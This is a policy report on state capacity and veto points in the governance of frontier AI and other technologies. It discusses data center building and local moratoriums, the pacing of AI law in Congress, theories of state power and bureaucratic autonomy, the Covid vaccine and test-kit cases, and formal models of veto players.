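# State capacity and veto points in the governance of AI and other transformative technologies

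## The question and its background

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Veto points are the stages at which someone can stop a decision, whether a legislature, a court, an agency, a town council or a private citizen who sues. For more than a decade, some American writers have argued that the United States has so many veto points that it can no longer build or govern well. They had railways, harbors and housing in mind. The same argument now bears on artificial intelligence, where the facts are unusual and may not fit it neatly.

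*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that American companies take about 24 months to put a large AI data center into service, counting from when a project has its main permits and a settled power source, and assuming a friendly location such as Texas. Of the ten countries it compares, only the United Arab Emirates is faster, at 22 months, while Germany takes 42. In late September 2026, Congress was still arguing about whether and how to pass a general AI law. Its members had introduced dozens of bills, but the only one with a plausible chance before the November elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Meanwhile, hundreds of local governments tried to stop data centers (Scripps News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026).

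Whether the American state is weak or strong on data centers depends on the task and the level of government. The speed of construction suggests strength, but private companies do the building and the government mostly has to let them. Congress's silence suggests weakness, but a town that votes to halt a billion-dollar project doesn't look weak. President Trump has signed orders to fast-track data centers, while New York's governor froze environmental permits for the larger ones for a year in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*).

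### Four tasks

Governing a technology involves at least four jobs, and a country can be good at one and very bad at another. Building means getting a physical thing into service, whether the government builds it or allows a company to. Making rules means enacting requirements that are general and binding. Enforcing restraint means making an actor stop, or stay within a limit, when it would rather carry on. Reaching international agreement means settling terms with other governments and then getting those terms accepted at home.

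The European Union has had a general AI law since 2024, while the US Congress has not passed one. But the EU has made much less progress in building AI infrastructure. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", large computing sites with public support. That same month, OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that nobody had started construction more than a year after the Commission announced the program.

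A government can also pass a rule quickly without restraining anyone. On November 6, 2026, the mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on "mega data centers". The city council approved it on November 10 with immediate effect. But Boise had no pending application for such a data center, as Greenwood (2026) noted in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, so the rule restrained nobody at the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked local moratoriums across the country project by project and concluded that most did not affect a project's site, permit or timeline. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the firm expects delays to about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas concerned, excluding a separate pause in Texas. That may understate the effect of local opposition,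 since companies also abandon contested projects where no moratorium applies. Stan cites a count of more than 50 data centers cancelled in roughly the first seven months of 2026.

Restraint can also succeed where building fails, and sometimes because building fails. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland, in California, set out to dredge its harbor for a new class of container ship. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the plan, and litigants challenged one scheme after another for disposing of the toxic sediment. The port got its final plan in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama retells the case in The American Interest, a policy magazine, as an example of dysfunction, which it plainly was as a construction project. As enforcement of environmental law against a powerful public body, however, it worked. We can't judge whether the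 protection justified the delay and expense by appealing to "capacity" alone.

Nuclear testing is the clearest case of a country practicing restraint but failing to commit to it by international agreement. In 1996, the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. The Senate rejected it in 1999, although the country had not conducted a nuclear test for seven years.

### What frontier AI is, and what it needs

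A technology is transformative when it changes how a whole economy or society works, on the scale of the steam engine or electricity. It is high-stakes when mistakes with it could do great, irreversible harm. A technology can have one property without the other. The shipping container transformed world trade without anyone fearing a catastrophe, while a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses is high-stakes even if it never changes daily life.

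Advanced AI may turn out to be both useful and dangerous, and governments have to act before they know. Bullock (2026), a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes possible futures ranging from systems that are mostly harmless and very useful to systems "perhaps even capable of causing human extinction". Wrongly blocking a harbor project wastes money and years, while wrongly approving one damages a single bay. If the most dangerous systems Bullock describes are possible at all, wrongly approving one could do incomparably more harm, and the case for removing veto points has to account for that risk.

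Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on specialized chips, which process vast amounts of text and other data while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers that make up the model. Training requires industrial-scale infrastructure, but the finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

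Chips account for most of the capital cost of a current data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate of about 80 percent for computing equipment, with the building, electrical systems and everything else making up the rest. Chips cost roughly the same everywhere and need replacing every three to six years, so cheap land and labor help a country less than one might expect.

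Electricity generally costs less than a tenth of an AI data center's annual revenue in the United States, so companies can afford a high price, but they struggle to get enough of it connected. Developers now plan single sites that need a gigawatt or more, and a gigawatt is the whole output of a typical nuclear power station. In 2023, new power sources in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which step voltage up and down between power lines and users, take more than two years to arrive in North America. Some companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines next to the data center, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues regard this as a partial solution at best.

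These physical needs determine where a government can intervene. A county board or a utility can refuse a data center because it needs land, permits and a power supply. Training a model inside an existing data center needs no such approval, and a council that blocks a building learns nothing about what the company trains elsewhere or how carefully it tests the result. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* adds that slower construction will not end the demand for computing power.

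*The Compute Coalition* reports that about three quarters of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity was in the United States in 2025, and less than 5 percent was in the European Union. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. American institutions therefore have the most to govern, and their decisions carry unusual weight. Critics of veto points also consider these institutions the most gridlocked.

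### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than the law that applies to it. Lawyers and policy researchers call this the pacing problem, and American AI policy is an example. In March 2023 Merve Hickok, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group CAIDP, told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage what was coming. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took up the subject that year and did much of the work behind closed doors. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls that choice "a consequential mistake". In November 2026 Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and to Schumer's rival for the leadership, Chris Van Hollen. He complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee to help it keep up (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

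AI kept advancing while Congress worked on legislation to govern it. As late as 2024, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), people knew AI best as a help with straightforward tasks such as researching information. By the end of 2026, senators were writing to one another about AI hacking, and Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. A data center takes about two years to go from approval to running its first chips, which is as long as a Congress lasts.

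The term "pacing problem" covers two problems that need different remedies. The first is that legislatures are slow to pass laws. The second, which political scientists call policy drift, is that a law's text stays the same while circumstances change, so the law stops doing what its drafters intended. If Congress had passed an AI statute in the summer of 2023, for example, it would have been written for the chatbots of that year. Removing veto points helps with slowness, but it helps with drift only if legislators keep amending the law or delegate updates to an agency whose staff understand the technology. Delegation therefore depends on state capacity. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a proposal with a part for each problem. The plan calls for enforceable guardrails immediately and a longer-term framework "capable of keeping pace with tomorrow's advances", which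 looks much harder to achieve.

Rules written early may fit the eventual technology badly. Bullock and a co-author, Christoph Winter, therefore propose what they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy rules for now while building up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Bullock points to Britain, whose AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Britain is also slower at building, at an estimated 34 months for a data center. The proposal usefully separates acquiring the ability to act from deciding to use it, but a veto point may still block the decision of a government that has the ability.

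### How the debate developed

The debate over veto points predates the one over AI. In a 2013 essay in *The American Interest*, Fukuyama described the American system of checks and balances as a "vetocracy", meaning rule by veto. He followed it in 2014 with "America in Decay", in *Foreign Affairs*. He criticized the system of government as a whole, especially the courts, Congress and the lobbies, and the harbor at Oakland was one of several examples. "Too Much Law and Too Little Infrastructure", published in *The American Interest* in 2016, narrowed the criticism to public works and the environmental studies that federal law requires before approval.

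Fukuyama's term "vetocracy" reached a wider public in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. In an essay called "It's Time to Build", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lamented that the United States could not produce enough virus tests or even enough cotton swabs. Ezra Klein, then a journalist at Vox, replied with "Why we can't build". Klein had covered Congress for almost twenty years and had seen plenty of people who wanted to build things. He used the term to explain why their proposals failed. The reply drew praise, but *Ezra Klein On Vetocracy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reasonably asked how a government supposedly unable to do anything could keep producing more regulation every year.

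Klein went on to make the case in *The New York Times*, in columns such as "What America Needs Is a Liberalism That Builds", and several books made the argument in 2025. Klein and Derek Thompson wrote *Abundance*. Marc Dunkelman wrote *Why Nothing Works* and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he wanted neither an all-powerful planner nor a system in which any single objector can win. Dan Wang's *Breakneck* added a comparison with China.

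Those books grew out of frustration over things that most of their readers wanted more of. In *Build, Interrupted*, a 99% Invisible podcast interview, Klein said *Abundance* started with the question "what do we need more of and how do we get it?" Americans have not agreed on whether they need more AI. Greenwood reports that by the day after the November 2026 elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers that year and had chosen tighter control in 46 of them.

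## What state capacity is

In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2016) describe state capacity as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome its makers intended. Whether a country should have more AI is a political choice, and state capacity affects how well the government can carry out that choice. Suppose two governments pass the same law against tax evasion. If evasion falls further in one country because officials there can find and punish evaders, that country has more capacity for this task. High tax revenue is weak evidence of capacity in a country where everybody would have paid anyway, because capacity depends on the difference the policy makes.

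State capacity is distinct from the size of government, because a government can attempt little and do it well, or attempt a lot and do most of it badly. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) cites Fukuyama's view that the American state has a fairly narrow range of activities but is very strong at making and enforcing laws within it.

Capacity is also different from speed. Boise passed its moratorium quickly, but that doesn't show that the city could enforce it against a determined developer. Speed does matter when time is part of the task. For example, even a good vaccine fails if it arrives after the epidemic has ended.

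Capacity is also different from freedom from constraint, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like "power". Lindvall and Teorell call a state autonomous to the extent that society does not control it, and capable to the extent that it can change what people in society do. A government might have autonomy without capacity, or capacity without autonomy.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

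The sociologist Michael Mann gave this distinction its standard form in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the queen in Lewis Carroll's Alice books who shouts "off with his head". She has unlimited despotic power over anyone in the room but has trouble reaching people who are out of her sight. A modern democracy lacks that despotic power but has the infrastructural power to tax people's wages before they receive them, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

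The two kinds of power vary separately, so Mann arranges states in a table with four cells.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: the medieval European state, which governed through lords, clergy and towns | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies, such as Britain |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome, which had its own officials but limited reach into daily life | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

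These are ideal types, which real states only approximate. Mann thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He makes the point in passing and without figures, so it is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that a government which consults nobody will get more done. Freeing American officials from lawsuits and hearings would move the country down the table, toward more despotic power, but would not by itself give those officials engineers, records or inspectors.

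Mann sees some connection between despotic and infrastructural power. A state with great reach makes more binding rules, which makes despotic treatment of individuals and marginal groups more likely. A later article, *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, adds that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives companies and civil society groups channels to contest what the state does. For instance, a permit system lets an agency reach every developer, but it also gives every objector a place to send objections. Some apparent obstruction therefore results from the state's reach.

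### How much freedom officials should have

Mann's table treats the state more or less as a unit. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama 2013) examines the relation within it between politicians and the officials who work for them. Fukuyama complains that political scientists have studied the institutions that check power far more than those that use it. He proposes judging an executive branch on its capacity, which consists of resources and a professional staff, and on its bureaucratic autonomy, which is the freedom politicians leave to officials. Autonomy shrinks as politicians' instructions become more numerous and detailed. For example, an order to buy an advanced fighter aircraft leaves officials much more freedom than an order to buy one from contractors who create jobs in certain congressional districts.

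Fukuyama expects the quality of government to rise with officials' autonomy up to a point and then fall. With too little autonomy, officials follow rules that conflict or that nobody can satisfy. His example is Amtrak, the American passenger railway, which could become profitable and efficient if Congress did not require it to serve thinly populated rural areas. With too much autonomy, officials start choosing the goals as well as the means. Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second had excellent, highly autonomous militaries, which took over foreign policy from the politicians.

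The best level of autonomy for an agency depends on its capacity. Strict rules limit the damage that self-interested political appointees can do, but they mostly prevent well-trained professionals from using their judgment. Fukuyama therefore suggests that the United States needs more bureaucratic autonomy, while Nigeria and China need less. In India, the best level varies by agency. After a scandal over the sale of radio spectrum, the agency running the auctions needed tighter rules, while Hyderabad's water authority needed relief from conflicting political demands.

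This is an argument against deregulating government wholesale. Removing procedures from an agency with a weak staff could make its work worse, so it would make sense to hire first. But the upside-down U is a hypothesis. Fukuyama drew the curves without data, to illustrate an argument, and concedes that nobody has a good measure of autonomy. Scholars who replied to his paper also complained that it concentrates on governments and ignores governing by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). That omission is serious wherever companies do most of the work, as with data centers and Covid vaccines.

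### Measuring capacity

Researchers cannot observe state capacity directly, so they infer it from other measures, most commonly tax revenue as a share of the economy. Collecting tax takes records, trained staff and enforcement, and the revenue pays for everything else the state does. But revenue also depends on the tax rates a government chooses. The United States raised far more during the two world wars than in peacetime, which shows that in peacetime it taxes well below its ability. Governments can also raise money from oil without the administration that taxation requires. The type of tax is informative too, because income taxes are hard to administer, while customs duties need little more than control of the ports.

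Another approach is to ask experts to rate a country's bureaucracy, for example on whether it recruits and trains on merit. Hanson and Sigman describe a cleverer one, which uses the ages people report in a census. Where the state rarely gives people a reason to know their exact age, they round to numbers ending in zero or five, so more rounding indicates that the state knows less about its citizens.

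Hanson and Sigman combined 21 such indicators into a single score for each country and year from 1960 to 2015. They chose indicators of three abilities: raising revenue, keeping order and control by force, and administering policy. They then treated capacity as a hidden quantity that drives all the indicators at once:

indicator = c + λ × capacity + error

Here c is a constant for each indicator and λ is how strongly that indicator responds to capacity. A statistical procedure estimates the constants, the strengths and the hidden scores together by finding values that make the observed data likely. It can handle missing data, which matters because many indicators cover only some countries or a few years.

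The resulting score correlates at 0.81 with expert ratings of bureaucratic quality and at 0.66 with the tax share (1 would be a perfect match). It barely correlates with the number of police officers per head (0.03). One likely reason is that weak governments and governments at war hire more security forces because they are in trouble. The score also predicts outcomes that were not used to build it. In an earlier experiment, researchers mailed ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries to see which postal services would return them. Among countries with similar incomes, those scoring one point higher returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters. One point is a large difference, since scores run from about −2.3 to 3, but the result suggests that the index captures something beyond wealth.

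Such measures are often circular. Brambor and colleagues note in *The Lay of the Land* that scholars often infer capacity from results such as low crime or high vaccination rates, but capacity measured this way cannot then explain those results. Results also have other causes. Fukuyama cites the Coleman Report, a famous American study of the 1960s, which found that pupils' family and friends affected their learning much more than what the schools put in. Hanson and Sigman accept the objection and leave out school enrollment and infant mortality, but they acknowledge that the analysts who rate bureaucracies may still be swayed by how well a country is doing. Their capacity score correlates at 0.79 with income per head.

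A single national score hides differences between a country's agencies, which is a problem for the questions in this report. Hanson and Sigman looked for separate dimensions of capacity in their data, but only a model with one underlying dimension gave stable results. They conclude that taxing, coercing and administering support one another so closely that they are hard to separate. That seems right for comparing Singapore with Somalia, but all their indicators describe whole countries, so their method could not detect a government with one excellent agency and one terrible one. Fukuyama similarly criticizes the World Bank's ratings, which put China in the 60th percentile for government effectiveness in 2010. He questions what such a figure could mean for a country whose agencies and regions differ so much. A study he cites takes a more promising approach, measuring capacity separately in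 more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies.

### A vaccine and a test

In 2020, the US federal government took on two tasks against the same virus, and together they provided something close to a test of this objection.

On May 15 it announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership of the health and defense departments. The goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Companies normally expand manufacturing late in a vaccine's development, because a failed trial would leave them with useless stock. Warp Speed moved much of that risk to the taxpayer. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the government awarded six companies an estimated $12.8 billion between March and November 2020 for development work and an initial 600 million doses. It spread the money over three vaccine technologies so that the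 failure of one would not end the program.

The terms varied with what each company needed. In July, Pfizer got an order for 100 million doses at $19.50 each, to be paid as the doses arrived and only after regulators had cleared the vaccine. Moderna received $430 million in April, largely for trials, and a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses in August. That contract paid out as the company reached milestones, before any regulator had approved its vaccine. Moderna would also earn an extra $3 a dose if it obtained authorization by the end of January 2021, which it did.

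The companies also saved time by overlapping steps that usually follow one another. They began large-scale manufacturing during trials, and every company that reached the final, largest stage of trials started it before finishing the first. One company told the auditors that it normally spends six months reviewing data between the second and third stages but took three weeks this time. The companies also relied on animal and safety data from earlier vaccines built on the same technology. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) confirms that they still ran the small human trials that come before the large ones.

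The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear vaccines, used its emergency power to temporarily authorize Pfizer's vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's on December 18, after trials showed about 95 percent efficacy. The trials had followed participants for a median of two months after vaccination, whereas an ordinary license requires at least six months of safety data. The first Americans received their shots on December 14. The FDA kept its right to refuse throughout, but the government shortened the waits before and after the FDA's decision, and accepted that a refusal would waste a lot of money.

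By January 31, 2021, Warp Speed had missed its production goal, and Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. It is also hard to say how much credit the state deserves. Pfizer took no federal money for development, and the companies had mostly worked out the underlying technology beforehand, in part with government help. If capacity is measured by the difference a policy makes, Warp Speed probably showed more of it with Moderna, whose cash flow it supported, than with Pfizer, which might have had a vaccine by December anyway. But the program did what its designers most wanted, which was to turn a promising technology into large quantities of vaccine within a year.

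Earlier that year the same government had failed at a task that looks much simpler, promptly supplying laboratories with a working test for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began developing a test in mid-January 2020 and sent kits to public health laboratories in February. Within days some laboratories found they could not get the kits to work properly. Dark Daily (2024), a trade publication for laboratories, writes that this delayed the response "at a critical juncture". The CDC released a working kit in late February.

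HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes an agency poorly equipped to develop a test kit. The laboratory in charge had few resources for the job and no written procedures for it. There was a gap in oversight of the laboratory's work as the emergency grew, and the CDC had no quality system covering all its laboratories. The inspectors say only that these flaws may have contributed to the failure. BuzzFeed News traced the agency's weakness to decades of neglect by Congress, presidents and the CDC's own leaders.

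The CDC lost weeks in developing a test at the start of the outbreak, when a test is most valuable. It still had a working test within two months of China's publication of the virus's genome. That was quick compared with the vaccines, which took most of a year.

The comparison is imperfect. Warp Speed started months later, after Congress had passed more than $2 trillion in emergency relief, and the faulty kit was only one part of the American testing problem. The FDA, for example, repeatedly changed its emergency authorization policies to address the need for tests. Still, the Constitution was the same in February and December, and both the kit and the vaccines needed the FDA's authorization. Any national capacity score would have been practically the same too, so the explanation for the different results has to be more specific to each task.

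### The parts of capacity

A claim about state capacity therefore needs to name the task. "The United States has high capacity" is too vague to be right or wrong, but one can check the claim that the CDC could not reliably produce a new test in February 2020. Lindvall and Teorell identify revenue, skilled people and information as the three resources behind capacity. The pandemic suggests adding legal authority and the ability to use the resources a state has.

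- Staff must have the skills for the job. Warp Speed officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people as quality controllers at two vaccine plants that had not yet hired their own. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow makes a related argument about thinly staffed infrastructure agencies.
- Money has to reach the people doing the work. The government committed about $13 billion to Warp Speed in 2020, but the CDC made only about $340 million available to states and other local authorities to prepare for vaccination.
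- Information lets officials see trouble coming. Five of the six companies let federal officials into their plants to watch production. Local health departments, meanwhile, often did not know how many doses they would get or when. Agencies that supervise AI developers will need a similar view inside private companies.
- Legal authority allows officials to use the rest. Besides the FDA's emergency power, the government had the Defense Production Act, which lets it move its suppliers' orders to the front of the line. By December 2020 it had done so for 18 vaccine supply contracts.
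- The ability to act is what turns these resources into results. On February 6, 2020, according to G2 Intelligence, a newsletter relaying an investigation by National Public Radio, a CDC scientist running a final check found that the test kit could fail up to a third of the time. The agency shipped it anyway.

Lindvall and Teorell argue that researchers should multiply a state's resources together instead of adding them up, because plenty of one can't make up for the absence of another. A government that knows nothing about its population, for example, will waste much of its revenue. By the same logic, a larger budget would not have changed the CDC's decision of February 6. The agency already had the finding it needed but lacked a procedure or person to stop the shipment.

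## How veto points work

The effect of a veto depends on who holds it, what they want, and what happens after they refuse. In February 2020, a veto at the right point would have stopped the CDC from shipping faulty COVID-19 test kits. But a few more vetoes over Operation Warp Speed might have delayed vaccines by as many months as the program saved.

A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change policy. When a vote in the US Senate is a veto point, the veto player is the majority that controls the vote.

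### Tsebelis's model

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) set out the standard theory of veto points. Political scientists at the time mostly compared institutions in pairs, such as presidential and parliamentary systems, or legislatures with one chamber and those with two. Tsebelis wanted a single measure that would work for every combination of institutions, and he chose the capacity to change policy.

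In its simplest form, the model treats a policy as a point on a line. Suppose the line shows how strictly a government regulates some industry, with 0 for no rules and higher numbers for stricter ones. Each player has an ideal point, the policy it likes best, and likes other policies less the farther they lie from that point. The status quo is the policy now in force. A player accepts a proposal only if it is closer to the player's ideal point than the status quo is. The proposals that every veto player accepts make up the "winset" of the status quo. If the winset is empty, the status quo stays.

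Adding a veto player shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged, because the new player can reject proposals that the others accept but can't make them accept anything they would have rejected. This holds for any number of issues. With two issues, such as the defense and social security budgets, the players' ideal points lie on a plane, and each player accepts whatever falls inside a circle around its own point. The winset is the area where all the circles overlap, so adding another circle can't enlarge it.

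For an example on a line, put three veto players at 2, 5 and 9.

| | Player at 2 accepts | Player at 5 accepts | Player at 9 accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status quo at 4** | 0 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 14 | Nothing |
| **Status quo at 12** | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |

With the status quo at 4, the player at 2 wants looser rules and the other two want stricter ones, so no change satisfies all three. Without the player at 2, anything between 4 and 6 passes. The player at 5 rejects anything above 6 because it is farther from 5 than the status quo is. With the status quo at 12, all three players find the rules too strict. The player at 9 is the hardest to satisfy and rejects anything below 6, but that still leaves room for a large change.

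The same three players, with the same vetoes, are deadlocked in one case and flexible in the other, so the number of vetoes alone doesn't determine how hard it is for a government to change policy. In this example, the players can't agree to change any status quo from 2 to 9. If changes in the world shift a law's effects from 4 to 8, which is called policy drift, the players still can't agree to amend it.

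Tsebelis points out that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because disagreement doesn't always leave things as they are. Suppose the law at 4 has an expiry date, after which an older law at 12 would govern the industry. The player at 2 would now accept a replacement at 7, which it would have refused while the law at 4 was secure. The player at 9 would refuse to renew the law at 4, since 12 is closer to its ideal point. An expiry date can therefore break a deadlock, to the disadvantage of whoever liked the expiring law.

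The winset contains the policies that could pass. Which one passes depends on who gets to make the proposal. The model does not address whether officials could carry the policy out.

### When an extra player changes nothing

When policy options lie on a line, only the outermost veto players affect how hard policy is to change. If the players at 2 and 9 have vetoes, a veto for the player at 5 makes no difference. Any status quo between 2 and 9 is already stuck, and outside that range the nearer of the two outermost players is always the hardest to satisfy. Adding a dozen more veto players with ideal points between 2 and 9 would therefore not make policy any harder to change, but adding one at 11 would extend the deadlock to everything from 2 to 11.

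In *Political Institutions and the Determinants of Public Policy*, Haggard and McCubbins distinguish separation of powers, where different bodies can block a policy, from separation of purpose, where those bodies want different things. If a president and a legislature belong to the same party and will win or lose the next election together, the effective number of vetoes may be close to one, whatever the constitution provides. Haggard and McCubbins put Mexico and Taiwan, as they were in the 1990s or earlier, in this category. They class the United States as having both separate powers and separate purposes.

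The effective number of veto players can also change even if the constitution stays the same. In a parliamentary system, Tsebelis counts each party in a governing coalition as a veto player, so a country can go from one to three when a new government forms. In Germany, the number of chambers with a veto depends on the bill, because only some laws need the upper house's consent. Divisions within a chamber, unlike divisions between veto players, tend to widen the range of changes it accepts, because its members can form different majorities for different proposals.

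In practice, the hard part is finding out what the players want. Ganghof (2003), in a review of research on veto players, finds the basic idea very plausible, since people with a veto will presumably use it to further their interests. But an analyst who infers those interests from past vetoes explains very little by then using them to explain the same vetoes.

### Refusal, delay and concessions

A formal veto is a legal power to refuse. American presidents have one over legislation, and they issued 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 to 1992. Congress overrode only 104 of them, or 7 percent, by McCarty and Poole's count. These counts probably understate the power, because they leave out bills that Congress dropped or rewrote to avoid a veto.

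Other actors can only delay. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills, but the House of Commons can eventually pass them anyway, so Tsebelis counts Britain as having one chamber. That makes sense for legislation, since most laws are still worth passing a year late. Delay does more harm to a business that is paying rent or interest while it waits. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (Rinehart, 2024) describes Jason Yu's attempt to open a dessert shop in San Francisco. The owners of an ice cream business half a block away prompted a public review of the plan, and Yu gave up after 22 months.

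Threatening to block a project can also extract concessions. In Redwood City, south of San Francisco, a lawyer sued under California's environmental review law to stop 20 affordable homes that the charity Habitat for Humanity wanted to build. He complained, among other things, that the city had ignored the effect on views, including the view from his own house. He admitted to threatening other nearby projects with similar suits. One developer removed a floor of apartments to avoid court, and another abandoned a 91-unit building, though no official had refused either project.

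Rinehart is a critic of such powers and chose vivid cases, so they show how blocking works but not how often it happens. Not every concession is extortion. A developer who pays for a sound barrier because neighbors threatened to sue may only be sparing them noise that the project would have caused. Telling the difference requires comparing the harm the project would have done with what the developer gave up to get consent.

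### Vetoes over law and vetoes over projects

Tsebelis's theory is mainly about vetoes over law and general policy. A veto over a project stops one building, road or power line, often one that the law would otherwise allow. An observer can identify most of the players who can block a law from the constitution and the parties in power. It is harder to list everyone who can block a project, because any neighbor with a lawyer may be able to do so.

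Tsebelis accepts that interest groups, courts and well-placed individuals sometimes act as veto players. He leaves them out when comparing countries because he assumes such variations cancel out across many issues and years, but he adds that a study of a single case has to identify all of them. His count for a country is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to carry out a particular project there, such as dredging a harbor.

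A country can have many vetoes over law and few over projects, or the reverse. The two affect each other because legislatures create project vetoes, and only legislatures or courts can remove them. A government that can pass laws easily can readily grant rights to sue or object. Once somebody benefits from those rights, withdrawing them is hard if many players can block a law.

The two kinds of veto have nearly opposite effects on AI developers. Senators who block a safety bill leave developers free to carry on, while a county board that rejects a data center stops a developer from building it. Someone who says AI policy has too many veto points could therefore mean either that AI has too few rules or that it faces too many obstacles.

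### How consents multiply

Tsebelis's players are predictable once we know their ideal points. Someone applying for permits often can't predict the answers, so it is natural to think in probabilities. If each of n approvers says yes with probability p, and their answers are independent of one another, the chance that all of them say yes is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

A project that needs ten approvals, each 95 percent likely, has about a 60 percent chance of getting them all (0.95¹⁰). If each approval is 90 percent likely, the chance falls to about 35 percent. With fourteen approvals at 95 percent, the project is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. These figures apply to serial approval, where everyone must say yes. In parallel approval, one yes is enough, so extra approvers improve the odds. *Veto players in presidential regimes*, a simulation study, calls someone whose yes is enough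 a "decisive player".

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made the multiplication famous in the 1970s with a book about a federal agency's troubled projects in Oakland. *Implementation*, Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book, reports their conclusion that a program needs a clearance at every decision point, and that the chance of success falls so fast as the points add up that it is incredible that federal programs are ever implemented.

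Federal programs do get implemented, though, so something in the calculation must be wrong. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the proof depends on its assumptions, of which independence is the weakest.

Approvers often decide on the same grounds. If ten agencies all refuse the same 5 percent of projects, say the ones that would pollute a river, then 95 percent get through and nine of the agencies add nothing, like the player at 5 in Tsebelis's model. Approvers can also want opposite things. A fire department may want a wider road and the neighbors a narrower one, so that pleasing one annoys the other. In the worst case, each of the ten refuses a different 5 percent and only half the projects get through. So ten approvers who each pass 95 percent of projects could together pass anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, depending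 on how much their refusals overlap.

Applicants can also try again. Suppose each approver who refuses will consider one revised plan, with the same 95 percent chance of approving it. The chance of winning any one approval then rises to 99.75 percent, and the chance of winning all ten rises from about 60 percent to about 98 percent. Applicants can also negotiate several approvals together, or win over an influential approver early and hope that the rest follow.

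Persistence takes time, however, so requiring many approvals may cause delay more often than outright failure. Delays add up instead of multiplying, so ten six-month reviews take five years in sequence, but only six months if they all run at once. Warp Speed saved time in a similar way, by overlapping steps while leaving the FDA free to refuse the vaccine. A government can therefore often build faster without removing anyone's veto.

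### What a veto protects

Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), explains why a sensible person might want vetoes even though they can obstruct decisions. Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing how many of a group's N members must agree before the group acts, without yet knowing what the decisions will be.

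The person faces two costs. External costs are the harms the person expects when others make decisions against his or her interests. They are highest if any single member can act for the whole group. Suppose, for example, that anyone in a town can order repairs to their own street and charge them to all taxpayers. Everyone will order too many. As the number who must agree rises, external costs fall, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody will consent to being harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and these rise with the number who must agree. The best rule requires the number, k, that makes the sum as small as possible:

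total cost(k) = external costs(k) + decision costs(k)

Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, the others can replace a member who demands too much, but if it needs all 100, each member can hold out for the whole gain because the proposal fails without their vote. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, illustrates this with a zoning rule in some American towns. Any 20 percent of the nearby owners can block an exception, so a developer needs the consent of about four fifths of them. An owner who turns down compensation risks getting nothing, because too few of the others may join the protest.

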